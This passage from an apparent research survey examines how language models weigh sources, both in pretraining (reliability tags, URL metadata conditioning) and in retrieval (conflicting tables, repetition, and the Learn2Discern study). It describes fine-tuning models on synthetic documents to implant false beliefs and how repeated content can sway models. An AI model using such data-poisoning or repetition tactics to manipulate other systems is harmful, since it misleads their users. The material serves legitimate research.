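One explanation concerns gradients. For any text, the gradient tells the training software how to adjust the model's parameters to predict that text better. Suppose the model takes one small training step of size η on a definition *d*. The loss on a related question *q* then changes by roughly

−η ∇*L*(*d*) · ∇*L*(*q*),

where ∇*L*(*d*) and ∇*L*(*q*) are the gradients of the loss on the definition and on the question. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning the definition also lowers the loss on the question. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition by heart without getting any better at the question.

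Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured how closely these directions matched in a model that had completed only first-stage training. For definitions the model had never seen, the directions matched more closely under the reliable tag than under the unreliable one. The first stage had apparently changed the model so that new text from the reliable source would have wider effects.

The reason training leads to such a state is less certain. One theory is that training on small batches of text favours parameters for which the gradients of different batches agree. The effect did weaken as the researchers made the batches larger, and it practically disappeared when each step used the whole dataset. But the model then did worse on everything, so the test is inconclusive.

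The model might instead remember which tag each definition carried and ignore definitions with the bad tag when it answers. To check this, the researchers trained a simple detector to identify the tag from the model's internal activity during a question. The detector failed when the question used the usual word order. This suggests that the model discounts a claim while it learns, rather than looking up the claim's source when it answers. If so, asking a model why it doubts a claim would not reveal the source behind the doubt.

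### Documents that look credible

The random tags were perfect predictors in a toy dataset, but ordinary signs of credibility seem to have much less effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450 °F (350 °F is usual). For each claim, they mixed 40,000 model-written documents supporting it with as many ordinary web pages. They then followed up on Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work by changing how credible the documents looked.

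In one version of the documents, the people and institutions were real and well known. In another they were fictional, and a third version removed every sign of affiliation. The model accepted the false claims about equally often in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Acceptance depended more on how consistent the documents were with each other and how directly they stated the claim than on who appeared to be making it.

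Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document stating that somebody had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. This reduced acceptance of outrageous claims, such as a new law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model learned these plausible claims even though, when shown such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily recognised that it was not.

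These results are consistent with the tag experiment. In the first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model saw thousands of examples in which ignoring one tag improved its predictions. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, and doubting them didn't help the model predict any other text in the mixture. A model seems to learn to use a label only when the training data shows how reliable the labelled text is, which a respectable name or a warning does not do by itself.

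A model can also learn to rely on a label that introduces falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents, each of which began with its central fact inside a special tag. The aim was to make the model treat any false fact in that tag as if it had learned the fact in pretraining. In some tests the method worked nearly as well as training on each fact separately, but in others it fell short. It worked better with more training facts. The model probably learned to use the tag because the tagged fact helped it predict the rest of the document, whether or not the fact was true.

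### Junk data and domain names

Labels may also help determine what a model stores. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how many bits the models stored (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely). The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

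They then diluted the biographies with junk. One eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, too many for the model to learn anything useful about them. In the worst cases, the model retained a twentieth as much about the first group as it did without junk. When every useful biography began with the same special token, it retained about half as much as without junk. For a model with 100 million parameters, these ratios mean roughly 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with unlabelled junk, and 50 million with junk and labelled useful text.

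Unlabelled junk also did less harm when the useful biographies appeared 300 times instead of 100, reducing the amount the model stored by a factor of three rather than twenty. With both the label and 300 appearances, the model stored as much as it had from 100 appearances without junk.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. They conclude that a model can identify on its own the domains rich in high-quality knowledge and learn more from them. But the junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones, since the same random process generated both. They were junk only because their facts appeared too rarely to be learned. A different kind of junk, which repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, did no harm.

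The label therefore marked repetition, not accuracy. It would class a database of correct serial numbers as junk if those numbers appeared nowhere else, but would not class a site full of popular myths that way. Allen-Zhu and Li also used only two artificial sources and no real domain names, so their experiment could not show how a model would treat millions of websites that each mix common facts, rare facts and errors.

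### Web addresses in pretraining

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested labels on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, each document began with the name of its site, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model read this label but was not trained to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the labels out so that the model would also work on unlabelled text. They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". This last phase was necessary because a model that saw labels throughout training did worse on unlabelled questions than one that had never seen any.

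A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo's score. Labelling also worked better than filtering the same data more strictly, which gave 56.0%. Labelling doubtful pages instead of filtering them out lets a developer keep whatever is useful in them.

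The researchers then tried other labels:

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Site name | 56.7% |
| Full web address | 56.8% |
| A random string for each site | 56.7% |
| A short topic written by a language model | 56.6% |
| Only the ending of the site name, such as "org" | 56.2% |

The random strings worked as well as real site names, although they hid whether a page came from Wikipedia or a university and showed only which pages came from the same site. The model's prior knowledge of a site's reputation therefore can't explain the gain. Knowing which pages share a source seems to be enough.

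This doesn't rule out learned reputations, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were also random strings. A model could learn over many documents that one string tends to come before useful text. Gao and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation. The other is that labels help the model organise its training texts without learning which groups are better. The result for topics fits the second explanation better, because a topic such as "technology leader biography" groups pages from many sources, good and bad.

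On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, the MeCo model scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for ordinary training. But ordinary training on more data, or on more strictly filtered data, gave 37.8%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the 0.7-point difference is little evidence that labels improve truthfulness more than extra data or stricter filtering does.

When the labels were real names, the model also learned what kind of text tends to follow each one. Putting the name of a trivia site, factmonster.com, before questions that tested common sense raised the MeCo model's score from 54.7% to 60.9%. The name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Names of sites that didn't exist, such as factquizmaster.com, could also help. An invented site has no track record, so the model must have been responding to what the name suggested.

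### Addresses, quality scores and mixed results

Other researchers have confirmed only part of this. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, putting the full web address before 90% of documents. After 60 billion tokens, the model trained with addresses matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without them, but only when each test question came after five worked examples. With no examples, the final scores were almost the same (46.9% with addresses and 46.7% without). A longer prompt may help because it gives the model more evidence about the kind of source the text comes from.

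The team also tried MeCo's two-phase method and found no improvement over ordinary training. They suggest that the results may differ because the two studies used different datasets, models or testing software. The gain from labels is therefore less dependable than it would seem from either paper alone.

Labelling pages with their FineWeb-Edu quality score did not speed up training in this study. Adding the score to the address removed the benefit of using the address alone. If labels helped mainly by indicating page quality, the score should have been among the most helpful.

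Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up later the same year. They pointed out that the earlier scores had only three possible values, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages whose rounded score is 3, 4 or 5. When they used scores to one decimal place instead, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion without labels. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after 100 billion tokens, with five worked examples before each question.

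| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Site name only | 47.2% |
| The rest of the address only | 46.9% |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6% |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3% |
| Detailed topic and format | 47.3% |
| Five meaningless tokens, always the same | 47.1% |

The differences are small, and the researchers repeated the training only for labels that had improved on ordinary training. Still, the site name accounted for only part of the address's benefit. The rest of an address often describes the page, as in ".../wiki/Metadata", so it can work as a topic label. Adding the detailed quality score to the address gave no lasting gain, perhaps because an address already contains information about quality.

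The meaningless tokens gave some benefit even though they were the same for every document and so could not identify a source. The model appeared to use them to track quality, since its attention to them differed between high-quality and low-quality text. A model can thus estimate a document's quality from its contents, although quality here still doesn't mean accuracy.

### Useful for prediction or true

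All of these methods reward a label for helping the model predict text. Whether this favours accurate sources depends on the other text in the corpus. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that a source is right with probability *a*, and that a fraction *m* of the other texts on the question are right. If their errors are independent, the chance that the source agrees with a randomly chosen text is

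*am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*) = (1 − *m*) + *a*(2*m* − 1).

If *m*, the share of the other texts that are right, is above one half, more accurate sources agree with the corpus more often. When *m* is 80%, a source with 90% accuracy agrees with 74% of all the other texts, and a source with 60% accuracy agrees with 56%. The order reverses if *m* is below one half. When *m* is 30%, the more accurate source agrees with 34% of the other texts and the less accurate one with 46%, so a model that learned from agreement alone would learn to prefer the less accurate source.

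In practice, a source covers many questions, and most of the corpus is probably right about most of them. This helps a model identify careless sources, but not sources that repeat popular myths. If 90% of texts are right on each of 95 ordinary questions, and only 30% are right on each of five questions about myths, a source that is right about everything agrees with the corpus 87% of the time. A source that is right about the ordinary questions but repeats all five myths agrees 89% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time on every question agrees only 57% of the time. Training could easily teach a model to discount the careless source, but it would also create a slight incentive to trust the source that repeats the myths more than the one that is always right.

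Source labels are more likely to help a model track truth when wrong answers differ from each other. If 30% of texts give the right answer and the rest are split equally among 14 wrong ones, a source with the right answer agrees with 30% of the corpus, while a source with a wrong answer agrees with only 5%. This advantage disappears when the errors have a common origin. For example, Waight and colleagues traced scripted Chinese articles that were copied on many unofficial sites, and a label for the newspapers behind those articles would help a model predict the copies.

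Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment cannot separate truth from agreement with other training text, because an invented alias has no real identity. "Xyz is Cleopatra" counted as true only because the researchers had written answers that fitted it. If they had written answers that fitted the other tag's definitions, the model would presumably have learned to rely on that tag instead. They warn that common conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way, by making a false source appear consistently supported.

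True claims may still have some advantage, because a text can support a claim without repeating it. In the experiment, answers about a person's work or nationality supported a definition, and the model had to connect those answers with what it already knew. A true claim fits many facts that people recorded for unrelated reasons, while a lie will usually conflict with some of them unless its supporters alter those records too. The advantage is smaller for isolated facts, which have few consequences that a model could check. A specialist source that reports many such facts correctly may help so little in predicting other text that the model never gives its label much weight.

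A developer could try to avoid depending on the corpus by adding a first stage like Krasheninnikov and colleagues', with real source labels and answers that people had checked. The labels of accurate sources would then predict checked facts instead of popular claims. The researchers think that teaching models which sources are reliable could be very useful against misinformation, but nobody has shown that the effect occurs with real models' training data. The result would also depend on who checked the answers, much as Knowledge-Based Trust depended on Freebase. And if the effect of the 95% tag carried over, the model would learn the trusted sources' remaining errors too.

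## Government against social media: conflicting pages with named sources

Source labels can also matter during retrieval, when the pages that a model reads may disagree and usually carry a site's name or address.

Early work suggested that signs of credibility had little effect on models' answers. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models pairs of real web passages with opposite answers to a controversial question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding scientific references to a passage, or making its tone more neutral, had no effect or made the models less likely to give its answer. Adding a line saying the passage was about the question made them more likely to give it. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old, and the researchers did not show them where the passages came from, whereas later experiments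 have named the sources.

### Invented sources and conflicting tables

For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert invented both the facts and the sources, so that a model could not rely on what it had learned about a real person or newspaper. They started with tables describing 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other entities. They then changed one value at a time to an equally plausible one, producing 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in a single fact.

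In one example, a table from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 14 August 1987. A table from a social media user with a name like @AthleticStub3286 gives it as 15 October 1986. The tables are otherwise identical, and the model has to choose one of the dates. The other sources in the experiment were private individuals with common American names and newspapers named after invented places.

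The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the model's answer. For an answer A, the preference for its source is

P(A when the tables name their sources) − P(A when they do not).

Suppose a model gives the 1987 date a 55% probability without sources and 75% with them. Its preference for the registry over the user is then 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because many models tend to favor either the first table or the second.

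They tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than today's leading ones.

### Government first, individuals last

Across the 13 models, the overall order of preference was government, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, with little difference between the last two. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both types of individual. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions. All the models also preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available".

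Models also tended to favor popular sources, choosing newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with 5,000 or less, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. When the researchers presented the circulation figures as article numbers instead, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just responding to a large number. Most models also slightly preferred local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people.

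The invented facts had no true version, so these results don't show that the models chose true answers. A civil registry is presumably a better source for a birth date than an anonymous account, so preferring government sources would often help. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model would favor a propaganda ministry's claims as much as a registry's. The researchers don't recommend their ranking as a standard, and they mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than a Soviet newspaper.

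The models also had to choose between two answers when neither was clearly better. In a follow-up, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Most models seldom chose it, even without any sources. OLMo 2 7B gave it an average probability of 0.2%, while Qwen 2.5 32B gave it 59%. Eleven models still ranked the four kinds of source in the same order as before.

### Repetition outweighs the source

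The researchers then tested one government table against a conflicting answer that social media users agreed on. They presented the users' answer in three ways and measured how far each shifted the models' preference compared with a single table from one user.

| How the social media answer appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |
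| One table that named two users | 6.2 points |

Both kinds of repetition overturned the preference for the government's answer in all 13 models, but the preference held when one table named two users.

Weighing the evidence properly would give a different result. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the registry is right 90% of the time and each user 60% of the time. Against one user, the odds for the registry are 9 / 1.5 = 6, a probability of 86%. A second independent user lowers the odds to 9 / 1.5² = 4, or 80%. Neither putting the two users in separate tables nor repeating one user's table should change the result. In the experiment, most of the effect came from repeated text, and little came from the number of sources.

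The preference for government was sometimes small enough that repetition could easily overturn it. In Gemma 3 4B, the preference was only 3.4 points, while repetition shifted the result by 33.2 points. Most models even preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with a named source.

The tables in this experiment were exact copies, but reworded copies can also have an effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) gave models up to ten passages that opposed their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed its answer in 64% of cases when the passages came from different web documents, and in 76% when they were paraphrases of one document. The difference was 6 to 9 percentage points for three other models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so they may also have been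 clearer than ordinary web pages.

Repetition mattered less when the model started with a passage on each side of the question. Llama 3.1 70B then responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, although smaller models sometimes still responded more to paraphrases. Search results that include both sides may offer some protection against repetition.

Even splitting a text into several records can give it more influence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gave four small models 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. The four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 points more than the single record did. Some of this difference came from the extra headings and labels. When both versions had the same layout, the difference was 1 to 13 points.

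The researchers also wrote four short texts in different genres from one invented advertising brief. Presenting these as four records instead of one increased their influence by 10 to 27 points in three models but reduced it by 4 points in Mistral 7B. A marketing or propaganda campaign could therefore gain influence over some models by publishing the same claims in several forms.

### Instructions, retraining and grouping

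The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore repetition. Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources, which ended with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but only Llama 3.1 70B fully returned to its original order of preference.

They got better results by retraining Gemma 3 4B. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to give the teacher's answers even when a table appeared twice. The training minimised

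0.2 × D(teacher on *U*, student on *U*) + 0.8 × D(teacher on *U*, student on *R*),

where *U* is a prompt without repetition, *R* is the same prompt with one table repeated, and D measures how far the two models' answer probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's original preferences, and the second teaches it to ignore the repeated table.

The training prompts included only newspapers and private individuals as sources, but repetition also had less effect on the student when the sources were governments and social media users. The shift caused by repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The student was also instructed to consider credibility, so the retraining doesn't account for all of this improvement.

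The remedy weakened the model's preference for a government table over one without a source from 29.6 to 21.5 points, about 73% of its original strength. The student also treated matching tables from two different users more like a single table that named both. This is reasonable if one user copied the other, but it could lead the model to undervalue independent confirmation.

Removing copies before the model reads them would be more direct. *Whose Facts Win?* notes that this would work for its identical tables but would be harder with real web pages. Liu, Zhou and Wang propose grouping records by original source and giving each group a limited weight. Software that looks for exact or near copies failed to connect any of their reworded advertising texts. Software that compares meaning grouped them correctly, but the texts followed regular templates and were probably easier to match than real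 pages. Liu, Zhou and Wang also point out that no program can always recover a text's origin from its words, because the same words could have come from one source or several.

The preference and repetition results in *Whose Facts Win?* come from a narrow task. The models picked an answer from tables without being able to reason step by step or write a full reply. All the prompts were in English, and both answers were equally plausible, whereas real pages often make claims that are implausible in themselves. Reasoning could reduce the effect of repetition, but there is little evidence either way. Naphade found that asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the models' average probabilities by less than half a point, but the models had already answered by then.

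### Setting aside untrustworthy pages

A model may favour the more reliable of two sources and still repeat an unreliable one when it has no other. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested for this in *The SMeL Test*, using invented institutions, crimes and disasters. They had GPT-4o write pages about them in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, The New York Times, 4chan and a fan fiction site. They gave each page a matching web address and told the models being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

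In one task, the only page with an answer came from an untrustworthy source, and the model was supposed to answer "I don't know". In another, a reliable page and an unreliable one gave slightly different figures, such as budgets of $11 billion and $9.5 billion for the same institute. A third task asked for a factual summary, which was supposed to leave out anything found only on the unreliable page. The table gives the error rates when the unreliable page was from 4chan and the reliable page, if any, was from Britannica.

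| Model | Only the 4chan page had an answer | The two pages disagreed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

The last three models, which reason before they answer, nearly always chose Britannica's figure when the pages disagreed. This suggests that the weaknesses in *Whose Facts Win?* may be smaller in reasoning models. But o3 almost always repeated the 4chan page when it had no other source. This is a serious weakness for questions that only poor sources cover, such as those about the invented disease bixonimania.

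All the models could identify the more reliable sources when asked directly, but they did not always use that ability. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled a fan fiction page as not factual and needing caution, but its finished summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only on that page.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired 413 real Reuters articles with real articles from unreliable sites and inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of somebody's shirt. GPT-4o made errors on 29% of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24%. Most of Gemini's errors were "I don't know" answers, even though it often identified Reuters as more trustworthy. The reliable and unreliable articles were more alike in style than the invented pages were, which probably made this test harder.

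These models are all old now, and there is less evidence about newer ones. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3 32B on 100 controversial questions, giving them conflicting web pages for each. Slightly more than half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Asking for balanced answers made little difference. The score treats all sources equally, so it doesn't show whether the models followed the better pages.

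### Preferences among real outlets

With real sources, a model can also draw on what it has learned about each one. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories that differed only in the outlet named, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. It also ran similar tests with scientific journals and online shops. The models are small or old by current standards, with GPT-4.1-Mini one of the strongest. The larger models had stronger preferences and mostly agreed with each other.

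Some of these preferences were sensible. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. They responded less consistently to popularity than the models in *Whose Facts Win?* did. Some preferred news sources with more followers and others those with fewer, and the preference could reverse depending on whether the researchers asked about the sources directly or attached them to stories. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

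Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects coverage from the left, centre and right. For each event, a model chose one of three articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlet names changed which articles they chose. They chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

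The researchers also checked whether the models were only repeating a common association by counting how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training datasets. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. These counts therefore don't explain the preferences, although the researchers tested only one phrase. They did not test whether the preferred outlets were more accurate. Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment is closer to that question because it separates rated reliability from popularity.

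Newer models still prefer some sources over others. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Flash, that searched the web for products, hotels and scientific papers. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones. The researchers compared pairs of search results in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When a model chose only one of the two, it typically chose the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a site it preferred and the better item came from a site it tended to avoid. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse item only 2% of the time.

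Putting a preferred site's name on the same item made every model more likely to choose it, so differences between the items don't fully explain the models' preferences. Song and colleagues found that training can create such a preference. When one source had the better item more often in the training examples, a model learned to judge quality by the source's name. Balancing the examples weakened an existing preference. Models also relied more on the source when the search result left out information about the item, and adding the missing details reduced that reliance.

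## Popular outlets against reliable ones: the Learn2Discern experiment

When a model prefers one real news outlet to another, the preferred outlet may be more reliable or just better known. Reliability and popularity are hard to separate in ordinary use. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found that the US outlets Google showed most often had a median expert rating of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for the others. But once the analysis controlled for popularity, the ratings had no relationship with how often an outlet appeared. In July 2026, Ashkinaze and colleagues published Learn2Discern, an experiment that separates reliability from popularity by including obscure outlets with high ratings and popular ones with low ratings.

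### Asking the same question twice

Each trial starts with a question that has a numerical answer, such as how many counties New York State has (62). Suppose the model answers 60. The researchers then tell it that a named outlet "said the answer is 124" and ask for its answer again. If it now answers 80, its answer has moved by 20.

The researchers created the claims by multiplying the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, so some claims were correct and the rest were badly wrong. The 4,248 questions came from trivia sets, web searches, US opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. Some were obscure, such as one about the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. The researchers paired the questions with 132 outlets and ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.

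The Learn2Discern experiment measured popularity with Open PageRank, a public reconstruction of Google's link score, so a "popular" outlet here is a well-linked one, which may not have the most readers.

Let *P*₁ be the model's first answer, *P*₂ its second, *C* the claim, *T* the true answer and *R* the outlet's rated reliability. Learn2Discern defines two measures:

source discernment = ρ(|*P*₁ − *P*₂|, *R*)

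truth discernment = ρ(|*P*₁ − *P*₂|, |*P*₁ − *T*| − |*C* − *T*|)

Here ρ is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Source discernment is high if a model changes its answer more for more reliable outlets. Truth discernment is high if it changes its answer more for claims that improve on its first answer. In the example, the first answer was off by 2 and the claim by 62, a difference of −60, so a discerning model would hardly change its answer. In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, more than nine in ten agreed that chatbots should behave in both these ways.

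### Two very small correlations

Overall, the size of a model's update had a correlation of 0.07 with the outlet's popularity and 0.03 with its rated reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models rely on popularity roughly twice as much as on reliability, but note that both effects are small. Popularity accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in the ranked updates, and reliability for about 0.1%. The ratio might also be different for another selection of outlets, since the many trials involved only 132.

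The correlations may also be low partly because the experiment measures updates in raw numbers. A question about a large economic statistic can produce a far larger update than one about counties, which adds variation unrelated to the source.

A second measure avoids the problem by comparing pairs of trials with the same question and claim but different outlets. It gives the probability that the model moves further for the more reliable outlet, counting a tie as half. This was 51% or 52% for every model, against 50% by chance. Out of a hundred pairs, the more reliable outlet had the larger effect in only two to four more pairs than the less reliable one. So the models do respond weakly to reliability, even if the correlations understate their response.

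The table shows five of the models. The last column is the share of cases in which a model kept a correct first answer when an outlet gave a wrong one.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

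Newer models were better than their predecessors at truth discernment and at keeping correct answers. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones on both measures, although Qwen 2.5 14B had lower truth discernment than the 7B version. Source discernment showed no such trend, rising from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and then falling by almost half in GPT-5.

Models also tended to make better use of claims on question sets where their first answers were more accurate. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, the correlation between initial accuracy and the ratio of good to bad updates was 0.58. Retrieved claims may therefore help least on subjects where a model's first answers are often wrong.

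### When a model can reasonably ignore the outlet

The researchers assigned claims to outlets at random, so a respected newspaper was no more likely to give the true figure than a site known for hoaxes. A model that could recognise every true claim would have done best by ignoring the outlets, and its source discernment would have been zero. The measure therefore penalises a model for ignoring information that was useless in these trials.

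But the models received only a claim and an outlet's name, with no sign that the two had been paired at random. Outside the experiment, a reliable outlet's name is normally some evidence that a claim is true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a change of answer should be judged by the evidence available when the model makes it, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. By that standard, source discernment is a fair test. Truth discernment is more doubtful, because a model with no information about Angolan schools cannot identify which claims would improve its answer.

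Even a model that weighs evidence perfectly would often respond equally to good and bad outlets. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the rule for such a model. If a source's wrong answers are all equally likely, the rule weights each source as Knowledge-Based Trust does. With ten possible wrong answers, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its claim against the model's own answer by 90, and one that is right 60% multiplies them by 15.

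If the model always gives its most probable answer, the careful source changes that answer when the prior odds that its claim is true are better than 1 to 90, and the careless source when they are better than 1 to 15. The choice of source matters only when the odds fall between those two values. A model certain how many counties New York has should reject 124 from either source, and a model with no idea should accept it from either. A low score for source discernment can therefore come partly from questions that were too easy or too hard.

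This defence fits GPT-5 better than the older models. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, so in most of those trials it did not change its answer at all, whichever outlet had made the claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up almost half of its correct answers and tended to change its answer more when the claim was worse, so an ability to judge the claims for itself does not explain why it ignored outlets. Kawada and Kellis also found that models generally give their own first answers too little weight. In arithmetic tests of nine models, that weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, where 1 would be correct.

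Another possible explanation is that the prompts sounded like hearsay, since the model had only the user's word for what the outlet had reported. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested the effect of such wording by giving models the same sentence either as something they had learned or as something "someone said". With the second wording, the sentence shifted the models' probability estimates by 2 to 9 percentage points less in 13 of 15 test configurations, including those for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

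Ashkinaze and colleagues checked whether hearsay explained their result. They told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that a web search had verified the outlet's statement, or presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037. With 2,000 trials per model and wording, the check could have missed a small improvement but not a large one. Hearsay may make models more cautious about every outlet without making them more discerning.

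### Where the reliability ratings come from

The ratings in Learn2Discern come from Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. They compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 websites:

- NewsGuard, a company that scores sites on nine criteria
- Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates factual reporting and political bias
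- Ad Fontes Media, whose analysts rate articles for reliability and bias
- eight professional fact-checkers, who rated how much they trusted 60 sites
- a scoring of problematic sites that other researchers had compiled from existing lists
- the Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites

NewsGuard's criteria cover both accuracy and professional practice. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, NewsGuard considers whether a site publishes false content, corrects errors, and separates news from opinion.

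Rank correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Lin and colleagues filled in the missing ratings with statistical predictions, then calculated the single score that captured the most variation across the sets (68%). On this composite, Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05. The public version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company doesn't allow their publication, but Lin and colleagues report that including them makes little difference.

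Much of the composite is therefore estimated. The fact-checkers rated only 0.5% of the sites, so nearly all the scores attributed to them are estimates based on other ratings. The six sets also aren't independent. The Iffy index lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated as having low credibility, so agreement between those two adds little evidence.

A more basic objection is that the composite measures professional reputation. None of the six sets reports the share of an outlet's claims that are true. Experts who share an idea of good journalism could agree about an outlet without checking much of what it publishes. The composite also rewards a lack of political bias, so an accurate but partisan outlet loses points. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found a correlation of −0.35 between the scores and how strongly an outlet's audience leaned Republican. The correlation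 can't show whether right-leaning outlets are less accurate on average or the experts judge them more harshly.

Lin and colleagues reply that experts using different criteria ranked outlets similarly, which suggests that the differences between outlets are real. They accept that a bias common to all the raters would remain in the composite, and that a single score hides differences between an outlet's articles. For example, low-rated sites often reprint accurate Associated Press stories.

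The objection seems strongest for outlets with similar scores. Reuters is surely more accurate than Natural News (0.00), but the gap between the *Guardian* (0.75) and the *New York Times* may reflect style or politics more than accuracy. Learn2Discern divided outlets into high and low reliability at 0.7, which would put MSNBC (0.59) in the same group as Infowars. Its correlations used the full scores, so the cutoff affects the choice of outlets more than the results.

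Later composite scores can rely even more openly on a source's standing. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* is a dataset of 24,000 websites, partly inspired by Lin and colleagues' work. One of its sources is a ranking of the world's leading universities, and every university on the list gets the maximum score from that source. Universities are usually better sources than anonymous sites, but a place in the ranking is evidence of academic success, not evidence that anyone has checked what the university's web pages say.

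### Language models as raters of news outlets

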